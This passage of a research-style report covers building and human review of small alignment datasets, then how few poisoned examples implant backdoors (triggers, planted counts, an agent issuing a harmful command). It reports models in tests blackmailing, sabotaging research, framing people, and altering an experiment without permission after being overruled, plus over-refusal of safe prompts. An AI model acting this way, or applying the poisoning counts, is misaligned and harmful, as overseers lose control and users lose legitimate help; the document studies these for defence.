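p_source × p_category

where p_source is the share of the remaining set that comes from the same source as the example, and p_category is the share in the same category of harm. An example was at risk only if neither share was below average. The rule thins out whatever is most common and leaves the rare kinds alone.

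STAR-1 compares its dataset with SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 safety examples with reasoning. Before training, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters responded safely 45.4% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks. Training on 1,000 random SafeChain examples raised this to 67.1%, and training on all 40,000 raised it to only 70.6%. Training on STAR-1's 1,000 examples instead raised it to 93.3%. Another 1,000 examples, produced in the same way but given lower scores by GPT-4o, raised it to 83.9%. Both the policy-based writing and the strict selection seem to have helped.

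People wrote some of the original instructions, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the responses and GPT-4o selected which ones to keep. Wang and colleagues do not report that anyone read all 1,000 examples. A person could easily have done so, and might have caught errors that GPT-4o consistently misses.

Two models trained on STAR-1 showed the usual side effect of refusing too often, answering only 68.9% of harmless borderline questions. Adding up to 915 harmless variants of the training prompts raised this to 78.1% but lowered the safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%.

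STAR-1's effect on reasoning is in dispute. Wang and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.1 percentage points across five models. Xie and colleagues trained a different 7-billion-parameter model on STAR-1, and its average accuracy on reasoning tests dropped from 57.8% to 40.7%. They used different tests and a learning rate five times as high, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Developers should measure the loss on their own model rather than rely on either figure.

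Xie and colleagues blame the loss on the difference between the borrowed responses and the model's own writing style. When they had the model rephrase the STAR-1 responses before training, accuracy recovered slightly, to 44.1%. On a cruder dataset of short refusals, rephrasing raised accuracy from 18.5% to 48.7%. Reviewers need to read the responses after the model rephrases them, because otherwise it trains on text that nobody has read.

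Li and colleagues tried to measure coverage directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognizable ideas such as financial fraud. To find the features related to safety, they compared how often each feature j was active in safety prompts and in general ones:

Score(j) = log[p_safe / (1 − p_safe)] − log[p_general / (1 − p_general)]

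p_safe and p_general are the shares of safety prompts and general prompts that activate the feature. A feature with a positive score counts as safety-related. The researchers built a set of 1,200 prompts one at a time, always adding the prompt that activated the most new safety features per word. When they didn't divide by length, the method favored long jailbreak prompts, and the trained model did worse on simple harmful requests.

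The 1,200 prompts covered 91.7% of the features that a language model had separately labeled as safety-related, compared with 70.8% for a random set of the same size. The model trained on them was also safer on all six tests than the one trained on the random set, with an unsafe rate of 10.0% instead of 19.7% on one set of jailbreak prompts. However, a set chosen to cover as few features as possible beat the random set on three of the six tests. If feature coverage fully explained the gain, that set should have done clearly worse, so something else about the selected prompts, perhaps their brevity, may account for part of it.

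A Gemini model wrote the 1,200 harmless-looking-harmful prompts and their answers, and one professional annotator checked a random 200 of the prompts. The annotator judged 91% suitable, which implies that roughly a hundred of the 1,200 were not. Most of those were not identified, because the annotator didn't check the other 1,000 prompts.

### Writing examples from a list of harms

Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues (2025) built the Japanese dataset *AnswerCarefully* without a model's help. They adapted an English list of risks and had contracted annotators write 1,800 questions with answers to fit it. The list has three levels, with five broad areas, 12 types of harm and 56 specific harms. The researchers set aside six questions for each specific harm as a test, which left 1,464 for training, or about 26 per harm.

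People wrote every pair, so at least one person had read each of them. Suzuki and colleagues do not describe a separate review of all 1,800 to decide what to keep, so the set comes close to full review but may not meet the definition.

The annotators had no instructions to write about Japan, but 27% of what they wrote was specific to Japanese culture. A translated English safety dataset would have lacked most of that. Developers can use a list of harms to ensure that each topic appears, but they need writers who know the users to show how those topics come up.

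Suzuki and colleagues mixed the training examples into about 132,000 general instructions and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Japanese model on the mixture. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to the test questions, and the violation rate is the share it judged unsafe.

| Safety examples in the mixture | Violation rate | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 43.6% |
| 762, once | 35.7% | 53.8% |
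| 762, repeated 16 times | 21.8% | 63.0% |
| 1,464, once | 27.4% | 59.5% |
| 1,464, repeated 16 times | 15.3% | 71.9% |

An acceptable answer had to be useful as well as safe, so the model did not improve merely by refusing more, and its score on general questions didn't fall. Repeating the 762 examples helped more than nearly doubling their number did, but when both sets were repeated 16 times, the larger one was still clearly better. Even the best version gave unsafe answers to about one test question in seven, although every question came from a category in the training set.

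### Reasons as well as right answers

The most detailed comparison of small alignment datasets comes from Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three simulated tests, in which an AI agent has the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model took the bait in 22% of cases on average. (In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the study that introduced such tests, models misbehaved less when they stated that they were being tested, and the company had seen no such behavior in real use. The rates are useful for comparing datasets, but they don't predict what a deployed model will do.)

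The researchers first had Claude generate scenarios much like the tests, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to misbehave. Training on these lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then had Claude write the responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned to reason this way without being told to. In the transcripts, the assistant again did the right thing but now also discussed its ethical obligations, and the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling the amount of this data, to about 85 million tokens, reduced the rate to about 1%.

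A reviewer who checked only whether the assistant had behaved well would have approved both sets of transcripts, so reviewers of a small dataset need to judge the explanation in each response as well as the decision.

The best dataset looked quite different from the tests and consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to act more widely without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, asks what went wrong in an earlier automated shutdown, and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

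| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behavior only | About 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The advice data without the final rewrite | Not given | 19% |

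To make the advice data, the researchers divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should think and behave, into sections. For each section, Claude invented a dilemma, wrote the user's message, revised it to sound more natural, and drafted a response. A fresh copy of Claude then read the conversation alongside the section and rewrote the response to fit the section better.

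The final rewrite mattered most. Without it, the misbehavior rate was 19%, nearly as high as with no additional training. Leaving out the revision of the user's message raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

Claude wrote and revised all of these data, so they are not an example of full human review. They are a good candidate for it, since 3 million tokens is only four times the size of the invented dataset. Nobody has tested whether people would do the final rewrite as well as Claude did, but that rewrite had a large effect, which suggests that reviewers should be free to rewrite responses and not just keep or drop them.

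The result may not carry over to every developer, because Claude Sonnet 4 had already been through extensive post-training, while the developer in the invented case starts from a pretrained model. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why several of their methods work, though they have hypotheses. Responses with more ethical reasoning may also have differed from the others in ways that nobody measured.

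### How a gap in the data shows up

Kutasov and colleagues blame the original misbehavior on a lack of training examples with tools. Nearly all of the alignment data Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models was ordinary chats in which the assistant used no tools, but in the tests Claude worked as an agent that could read email and send messages. The researchers think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like an AI character from the science fiction in its pretraining text.

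Several results support this account. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which presumably weakened the link to the character that safety training had shaped. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehavior, although the stories were unrelated to the tests. When Kutasov and colleagues ran a scaled-down version of the usual alignment training on a smaller model, misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off.

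*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect such gaps. Compared with a chatbot, an agent receives different inputs, produces different outputs, interacts with its surroundings over many steps, and processes information differently. Behavior learned from short questions and answers may therefore not carry over to agent tasks. The paper cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

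Examples without tools can also teach a model to behave well with tools. The advice dataset consisted entirely of chats, yet training on it nearly eliminated an agent's misbehavior. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary chat prompts for reinforcement learning and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. The model then improved somewhat faster on the agent tests. Apparently, a chat example can cover an agent's situation if it teaches the right principle, and small changes in format can help the model apply that principle more widely.

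### Building the set

For the invented dataset, the developer would start by listing situations. The *AnswerCarefully* list of 56 harms could be a starting point, but situations differ in more than topic. The user may state a harmful purpose, hide it or have none. The request may come in one message or build up over several, and the model may have tools. For example, 50 topics, four ways of making the request and two versions of each (one harmful and one harmless) give 400 combinations, with an average of two and a half examples for each. Adding a second language would halve that average. The developer can't fill every combination, but can make sure that each topic and each kind of request appears several times. Situations where pretraining text is likely to set a bad example, such as an AI system facing shutdown, should take priority because gaps there do the most damage.

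The developer needs principles, each with a reason, before anyone writes examples. A principle for the dog question might be that the model should not help anyone secretly give a drug to a person or animal, because the people responsible for their care then can't watch for harm. Writers can use the reason to decide cases that the principle doesn't mention, and reviewers can check responses against it.

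There is less evidence that stating principles in separate documents helps. In the cheese experiment described earlier, from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), models learned different values from the same chats after training on different explanations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce this result on six models. The documents alone clearly shifted the models' values, but there was only weak evidence that they changed what the models learned from the chats. OpenAI found that a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. Putting the reasons in the responses themselves is safer, because reviewers will read them there and Kutasov and colleagues found that doing so had a large effect.

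The next decision is how many examples to include for each kind of situation. The invented 1,000 could be divided into 400 ordinary requests, 200 harmful ones, 200 harmless ones that look harmful, 100 longer conversations and 100 tasks with tools. Using as many harmful requests as harmless ones that look harmful follows Li and colleagues. A hundred longer conversations should be plenty, since 30 were enough to fix how LIMA handled them. The other numbers are guesses, to be corrected after testing.

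The developer should leave some topics and at least one kind of request out of training and test the model on them, since testing only on situations in the training set would show little about coverage. The test also needs enough prompts. If a model gives no unsafe response to 300 independent prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 1%. LIMA was tested on only ten malicious prompts, which is too few to support such a claim.

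When the model fails a prompt, the developer should add examples that teach the same principle in other settings, as the advice data did. Writing examples that closely resemble the failed prompt is the quickest way to make the model pass, but the prompt then measures only whether the model learned those examples. The developer should also replace the prompts that guided the changes with new ones.

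If training examples cover too few kinds of situations, the improvement may not carry over to others. Training on scenarios like the blackmail test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. In situations far from those scenarios, however, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that training on test-like scenarios lowered the test score without improving the results of a broader assessment. They consider such training risky because it hides misalignment without removing much of it.

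Even when a method generalizes well, a model can score perfectly on one set of situations and fail often on another. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the original tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put it in a new scenario, as an agent at an AI company whose objections to an experiment had been overruled. In eight of 20 runs, it blocked or altered the experiment without permission, though it told the team each time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures and had refined this one partly against Opus 4.5, so these rates are weak evidence of how often such failures would happen in practice.

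The final test prompts should therefore come from people who haven't seen the training examples. Zhou and colleagues attempted this for LIMA by splitting into two groups, one to write training prompts and the other to write most of the test prompts. They later admitted that the groups had talked enough to share some assumptions.

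## Reading every example: time, disagreement and missed errors

At an average pace, one person could read the whole invented dataset in about 39 hours, roughly a working week. Deciding whether to keep each example takes longer than reading it. Two careful readers will disagree about some examples, and both may miss rare faults.

### How long it takes

The estimate uses two conversions. A token of English text is about three-quarters of a word, so 750,000 tokens come to about 562,500 words. For reading speed, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert reviewed 190 studies with 17,887 participants and arrived at an average of 238 words a minute, as Warren (2019) reports in *Most comprehensive review to date finds the average person's reading speed is slower...* The time for one reading is then:

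hours = tokens × 0.75 ÷ (238 × 60)

Brysbaert included only studies of people reading for pleasure or comprehension, not harder tasks such as memorization. Reviewing examples is also harder than ordinary reading. Some studies of short passages found speeds just over 100 words a minute, and at 100 the hypothetical dataset would take 94 hours to read.

The times in the last column of this table include three minutes of judgment for every 750 tokens and are for two people doing all the work. Three minutes is a guess, which a developer should replace after timing the first 50 examples.

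| Dataset | Tokens | One reading | Two readers, with judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 80 answers, if all had the maximum length | 36,000 | Under 2 hours | Under 9 hours |
| The invented dataset | 750,000 | 39 hours | 179 hours |
| Anthropic's advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 158 hours | 715 hours |
| Anthropic's largest set of test-like scenarios | 85 million | 4,460 hours | 20,300 hours |

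If the two readers of the invented dataset disagreed about 200 examples and discussed each for ten minutes, they would spend another 67 hours combined. One person would need 18 more hours to reread 200 changed examples. The total is about 264 hours, or a little over five weeks for two people who each read closely for five hours a day. A single reader could meet the definition of full review in 89 hours. The other 175 hours are spent finding out how far to trust that reader and fixing the problems the readers find.

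At the same rates, the 3 million tokens of advice would take about 1,060 hours, which four people could finish in under three months. The 85 million tokens would take nearly 30,000 hours, or about 23 years for one person reading five hours a day. A large company could pay for that, but it would need dozens of readers who apply one standard consistently. For a small team, full review becomes impractical at a few million tokens.

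### A procedure for reviewing the set

The developer in the invented case could proceed as follows.

1. Write the standard before anyone starts reading. To the principles and reasons that the writers worked from, it should add examples on both sides of the line and say exactly what reviewers are judging. Many safety datasets pair a prompt with a response but have room for only one label. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, point out that people told to judge only the response may still judge the whole exchange. All the reviewers should try the standard on the same 50 examples, and the developer should rewrite whatever they understood differently.
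2. Have two people read every example separately, neither of them its writer. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) left out the ratings that participants gave to their own prompts, to avoid the same bias. Each reader should get the examples in a different random order, so that both aren't tired when they reach the same one.
3. Have each reader record a verdict (keep, correct or remove) and a reason that names the passage and the principle.
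4. Settle disagreements only after both verdicts are on record, so that the more confident reader can't sway the other. A third person decides the cases that the two can't settle.
5. Correct or remove the faulty examples. If a removal leaves some kind of situation without examples, write a replacement.
6. Have someone who didn't make the change reread every changed example in full. Replacements are new examples and need two readers. If the standard changed along the way, someone also has to go back to the approved examples that the change affects.

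Readers can disagree for different reasons. One of them may have made a mistake or misunderstood the task, which calls for better training and checks. The standard may be unclear, in which case the developer should fix the wording. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a ban on offensive language that leaves open whether a lesson may quote it. Or the readers may hold different values, and someone has to decide whose view the model will learn. A majority vote produces a label in all three cases but doesn't show why the readers disagreed.

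Recorded reasons help with this only up to a point. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. They instead fit a simple model to each annotator's past labels to see which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, make that person more likely to choose "unsafe". These models predicted more than 80% of the labels given by AI annotators. A reader might flag only a few dozen examples in the invented dataset, which is probably too few for this method.

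### Agreement about preferences and about harm

Zhou and colleagues measured annotator agreement on 50 paired comparisons of the kind they used to test LIMA, in which annotators could also declare a tie. A pair of annotators scored one point for the same verdict, half a point if only one of them declared a tie, and nothing otherwise. Agreement was 82% between crowd workers, 81% between a crowd worker and a researcher, and 78% between researchers. With only 50 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so these scores don't show that the researchers agreed less with each other than the crowd workers did.

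Zhou and colleagues found about 80% agreement when people judged which of two responses was better. Two reviewers of an alignment dataset won't necessarily agree that often, because they have to decide whether one response is good enough for a model to imitate. People can agree completely on which of two responses is better even when both are terrible.

Chance also affects the two kinds of agreement differently. If two people choose between two responses by tossing coins, they agree half the time. But suppose two reviewers each flag 20 of 1,000 examples as harmful, entirely at random. They will agree on about 96% of the examples, because both leave nearly everything alone. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

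κ = (p_observed − p_chance) ÷ (1 − p_chance)

Here p_observed is the share of items on which two people agree, and p_chance is the share expected if each person flagged items at random at their actual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the two random reviewers.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) shows that reviewers can agree on most examples but on far fewer of those that matter in a review, the ones at least one person considers harmful. Two people and a language model labeled 1,050 prompts with their responses, and all three agreed on 90% of them. Yet one person marked 161 as harmful and the other only 103. Even if all 103 were among the 161, the two people would have agreed on only 64% of the items that either considered harmful.

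Agreement also depends on the material. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* reports 0.80 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, for ratings of how harmful model outputs were. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabeled prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, and kappa was 0.55. In *DisaBench* (2026), which concerns harm to disabled people, two annotators agreed on 382 of 525 responses, but kappa averaged only 0.31. It was higher for physical harm and stereotyping, and only 0.09 for pity. Reviewers may well find it hardest to agree on examples where the assistant is kind in a way that some people find insulting.

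People also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each person gave to pairs of similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the typical annotator gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, to more than half of these pairs. In PluriHarms, the share was about a third. Similar prompts can deserve different scores, so not all of this is inconsistency. A developer could measure inconsistency more cleanly by mixing 50 examples that each reviewer has already seen into their work a week later.

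Human review can still be useful when annotators agree only moderately. In *Paved with True Intents*, training a classifier on the new human labels instead of the original ones raised its F1 score, which penalizes both missed harm and false alarms, from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding the annotators' judgments of what each user intended raised it to 0.822. The gain was small, but the prompts were difficult and the annotators often disagreed.

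### What an audit found in Anthropic's preference data

The Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) shows what can happen when agreement on preferences is used instead of a standard. Crowd workers chatted with a language model and compared pairs of its responses. For the harmless part, Anthropic asked them to provoke harmful answers and pick the more harmful of the two, but didn't define harm. The less harmful response was labeled "chosen".

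Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 chosen conversations in the harmless part, drawn at random. They had worked out three categories on an initial 400:

| Category | What the assistant did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declined for safety reasons, or explained the harm and gave advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Failed to understand, repeated the question or wrote nonsense | 44.5% |
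| Harmful | Answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions | 43.7% |

In one conversation, a user claiming to be a detective wanted to frame a homeless man for murder. The rejected response suggested accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The chosen response asked whether the detective had any homeless friends to pick instead. A crowd worker could reasonably call the chosen response less harmful, but no reviewer should approve it as an example for a model to imitate.

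The researchers read each conversation once. When they labeled 400 of them a second time, kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.50. The totals hardly changed, with 184 and 183 conversations marked unhelpful, 162 and 170 harmful, and 54 and 60 acceptable. The overall shares are therefore more trustworthy than individual labels, which makes the labels good enough for describing a dataset but not for deciding which examples to delete.

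To see what models learn from the data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models that had no extensive safety training. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, then applied preference training. They tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that may look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones.

| Model | Safe prompts refused: helpful part only | Safe prompts refused: full dataset | Unsafe prompts refused: helpful part only | Unsafe prompts refused: full dataset |
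|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

The harmless data did make the models refuse more unsafe requests. But the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they also counted many replies that apologized for not understanding. For example, when asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full dataset apologized and asked the user to rephrase. The models had apparently learned to reply this way from the unhelpful examples.

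Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but 20% of those with the word "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part of the data, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpful part. When the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, about 4% of the data, GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%. But its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%, and Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose slightly.

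Someone reading conversations one at a time could easily miss this pattern, because each refusal may be right on its own. After the readings, the developer should count how often each group appears in refused requests and in ordinary ones.

Chehbouni and colleagues didn't train a model on only the acceptable conversations, so their experiment can't show how much the bad ones contributed. Their audit does show that a small dataset isn't necessarily a good one. BIG-Bench, a well-known collection of tests, has 58 harmlessness examples, which a person could read in an afternoon. When the researchers labeled them by hand, they found 26% unhelpful and 12% harmful.

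### Other measured error rates

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of wrong labels in four preference datasets at 3.6% for HelpSteer, 6.1% for UltraFeedback, 39.0% for HH-RLHF and 47.8% for SHP. A language model labeled UltraFeedback and people labeled the other three, so the human-labeled datasets had both the lowest and the highest estimates. Labels assigned by coin toss would be wrong half the time, so either SHP's labels are nearly worthless or, more plausibly, many of the labels counted as wrong reflect differences of taste.

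Some evidence suggests that many of the disputed labels are wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a model to predict the human preferences in HH-RLHF, then reversed the 25% of labels that the model disagreed with. A model trained on the dataset with those labels reversed beat the version from before that training in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.0% when trained on the original labels. On a dataset of summaries, reversing 20% of the labels raised the win rate only from 59.4% to 60.2%.

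Smaller, more carefully made sets have lower error rates. The annotator who checked 200 of Li and colleagues' machine-written borderline prompts found 9% unsuitable, and the *ATBench* reviewers corrected one kind of label in 6.4% of their records. At similar rates, the invented dataset would start with 60 to 90 faulty examples. Most would probably be of a few common kinds that reviewers soon learn to recognize, but faults that occur only once or twice are harder to catch.

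### Why readers miss rare faults

Psychologists have studied this problem mainly with images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts a 2005 study in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose fourfold. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a similar pattern in a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

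Searchers could be getting worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or they could be demanding more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. If H is the share of real targets a person reports and F is the share of harmless items they wrongly report, then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher c means that the person is more reluctant to report a target. For example, a reader with d′ = 2 and c = 0 would catch 84% of bad examples and wrongly flag 16% of good ones. If c rises to 1, the same reader catches only 50% and wrongly flags 2%. That reader hasn't become any less perceptive, and an observer who saw only the false alarms would think the work had improved.

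In practice, rare targets mostly shift the criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion was on average 1.8 standard deviations higher, and sensitivity did not change significantly. Radiologists and security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished, so the true average shift may be smaller.

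Attention also matters. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people for *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attribute most of the misses to drifting thoughts. This is a good reason to limit reviewers to a few hours a day.

Rarity may also make reviewers flag too much. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items along a continuum without being told whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include milder cases. Harm in text also varies by degree, unlike the presence of a knife in a suitcase, and reviewers seldom learn whether a verdict was right. Halfway through a mostly clean dataset, a reviewer might miss a dangerous dosage and then flag a mildly rude joke. Rereading the standard's worked examples before each session might keep reviewers' judgments consistent, though these experiments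 didn't try it on text.

### Remedies that people have tested

Most attempts to help searchers have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including forced delays before answering and live eye-tracker feedback on which parts of an image the searcher hadn't looked at. Having two people search has given mixed results. It failed in one version, described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, in which the two searchers worked together. Readers work separately in the procedure above, which should make their mistakes less alike, but some faults are hard for everyone to spot.

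*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same reward. However, rarity influenced the searchers more than reward did.

The most promising remedy is to plant known targets among the real items. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. Students found a larger share of the real targets when the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among the 250 real ones and pointed out the T after each answer. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the share rose from 69% to 74%, with hardly any false alarms.

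When students searched for both T and O but the planted displays contained only one of the letters, the benefit did not extend to finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because planted targets drew people's eyes toward similar shapes. A reviewer who keeps finding planted medical errors may likewise get better at spotting medical errors but not flattery.

Feedback can help or hurt, depending on when people get it. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item made searchers even more reluctant to report rare targets, presumably because it kept confirming that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted items, which reminded people that targets existed.

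For the invented dataset, someone other than the reviewers could write 50 faulty examples, covering ten kinds of fault, and mix them in. The reviewers would learn of each planted fault right after judging the example. The results would also give an estimate of each reviewer's catch rate for faults like these. Catching 40 of the 50 would put it at about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 90%. That estimate doesn't apply to examples that a saboteur has disguised, or to traits that leave no sign in the text.

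The planted examples have to look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that airport screeners recognize some planted images as artificial, and that some show weapons where no terrorist would put them. Planting examples may also be no better than adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting did not improve sensitivity over double screening. The developer must also keep a list of the planted examples and delete every one before training.

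### Whose values the reviewers bring

Reading more carefully won't settle disagreements about what counts as harm. In *DisaBench*, four annotators ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order but differed on how severe they were. Each gave the highest ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability. A panel without disabled members could have agreed more but missed some of the harms.

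Small panels leave out many of a model's users. If a group makes up 10% of users, three reviewers picked at random from all users would include nobody from it 73% of the time. Developers usually pick reviewers from their own staff, who are likely to be more alike than the model's users. Such reviewers may agree often only because they share a background.

Adding reviewers and taking a vote doesn't solve this. Oesterling and colleagues found that demographic groups differed systematically in which safety concerns they put first, and a majority vote can hide the minority's view entirely. The developer still has to choose one response for the model to imitate, but can record who objected and why it overruled them.

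The developer also doesn't need a panel that represents everyone to review all 1,000 examples. If 40 examples concern disability, several disabled readers could review just those, which would take each of them about three and a half hours. The developer should bring them in before the readings start, while the standard is still a draft, because the standard determines much of what reviewers will count as a fault.

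## Planted examples: how many are needed and how likely a reader is to find them

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs to plant a behavior in a model hardly depends on how much clean data surrounds them. A reader could easily overlook 250 planted examples among a million, but they would make up a quarter of a 1,000-example dataset. This advantage of small datasets is limited because some behaviors need only about ten planted examples and developers usually train on a small dataset many times over.

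### A count, not a share

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that an attacker controls. If success depended on this share, larger datasets would be safer, because an attacker would have to supply more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models generally got more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared.

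The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents but didn't work with 100. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens, so adding more clean text didn't weaken the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of planted examples. After a single pass through 1,000 examples, 100 of them planted, one model refused every harmful request without the trigger and complied with 96% of those with it.

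They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch to German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

Some behaviors take far more planted examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent add a harmful command to its normal work under a particular condition. They varied the numbers of planted and clean examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs, and counted a run as successful if the agent issued the command at least 90% of the time when the condition held. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples succeeded, even when those examples were 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 planted examples, but showed no steady trend when the researchers grouped the runs by the share of planted examples.

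The boundary is not sharp. With one combination of planted and clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

Planting too many examples can also give an attack away. When planted examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often issued the harmful command on ordinary requests too. Only seven of 27 such models issued it on 2% or less of ordinary requests, compared with 31 of 36 models trained on at least as many clean examples as planted ones. If an attacker planted 750 examples in the invented dataset, only 250 clean ones would remain, and the backdoor would probably show up in ordinary testing.

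### Why some behaviors need only ten

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the invented case. They added ten planted examples to 1,000 clean ones and trained 12 open models on the combined set for six passes. The attack aimed to make a model include a chosen kind of word, such as a year or a place name, in one kind of writing. It used no special trigger.

When the models wrote poems, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average, and its success rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models in their most vulnerable setting. On two other writing tasks, the average success rates were 22.0% and 12.3%. The models' scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point on average, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the attack.

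*Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports similar results with the s1 reasoning dataset described earlier. Ten planted examples out of 1,000 made a model recommend a fictional chemistry textbook in 79% of relevant answers. The same number taught it a false idea about chemistry only 43% of the time.

| Study | Planted behavior | Passes | Planted examples and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thought-Transfer* | Recommending a fictional textbook | 3 | 10: 79% success |
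| Sun and colleagues | Adding a kind of word to poems | 6 | 10: 38.8% on average |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Switching to German | 1 | 50 to 90: over 80% |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Writing gibberish | 1 | 100: failure; 250: success |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Issuing a harmful command | 2 | Under 750: failure; about 1,000: often success |

These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different models and different definitions of success. But comparisons within a single study suggest that the threshold varies so much partly because some behaviors conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. In another *Thought-Transfer* experiment, ten planted examples made a model recommend a particular privacy product 69% of the time, but made it exaggerate the protection such products give only 22% of the time. The exaggeration has to compete with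 correct information from pretraining, while the recommendation only adds something to the answer.

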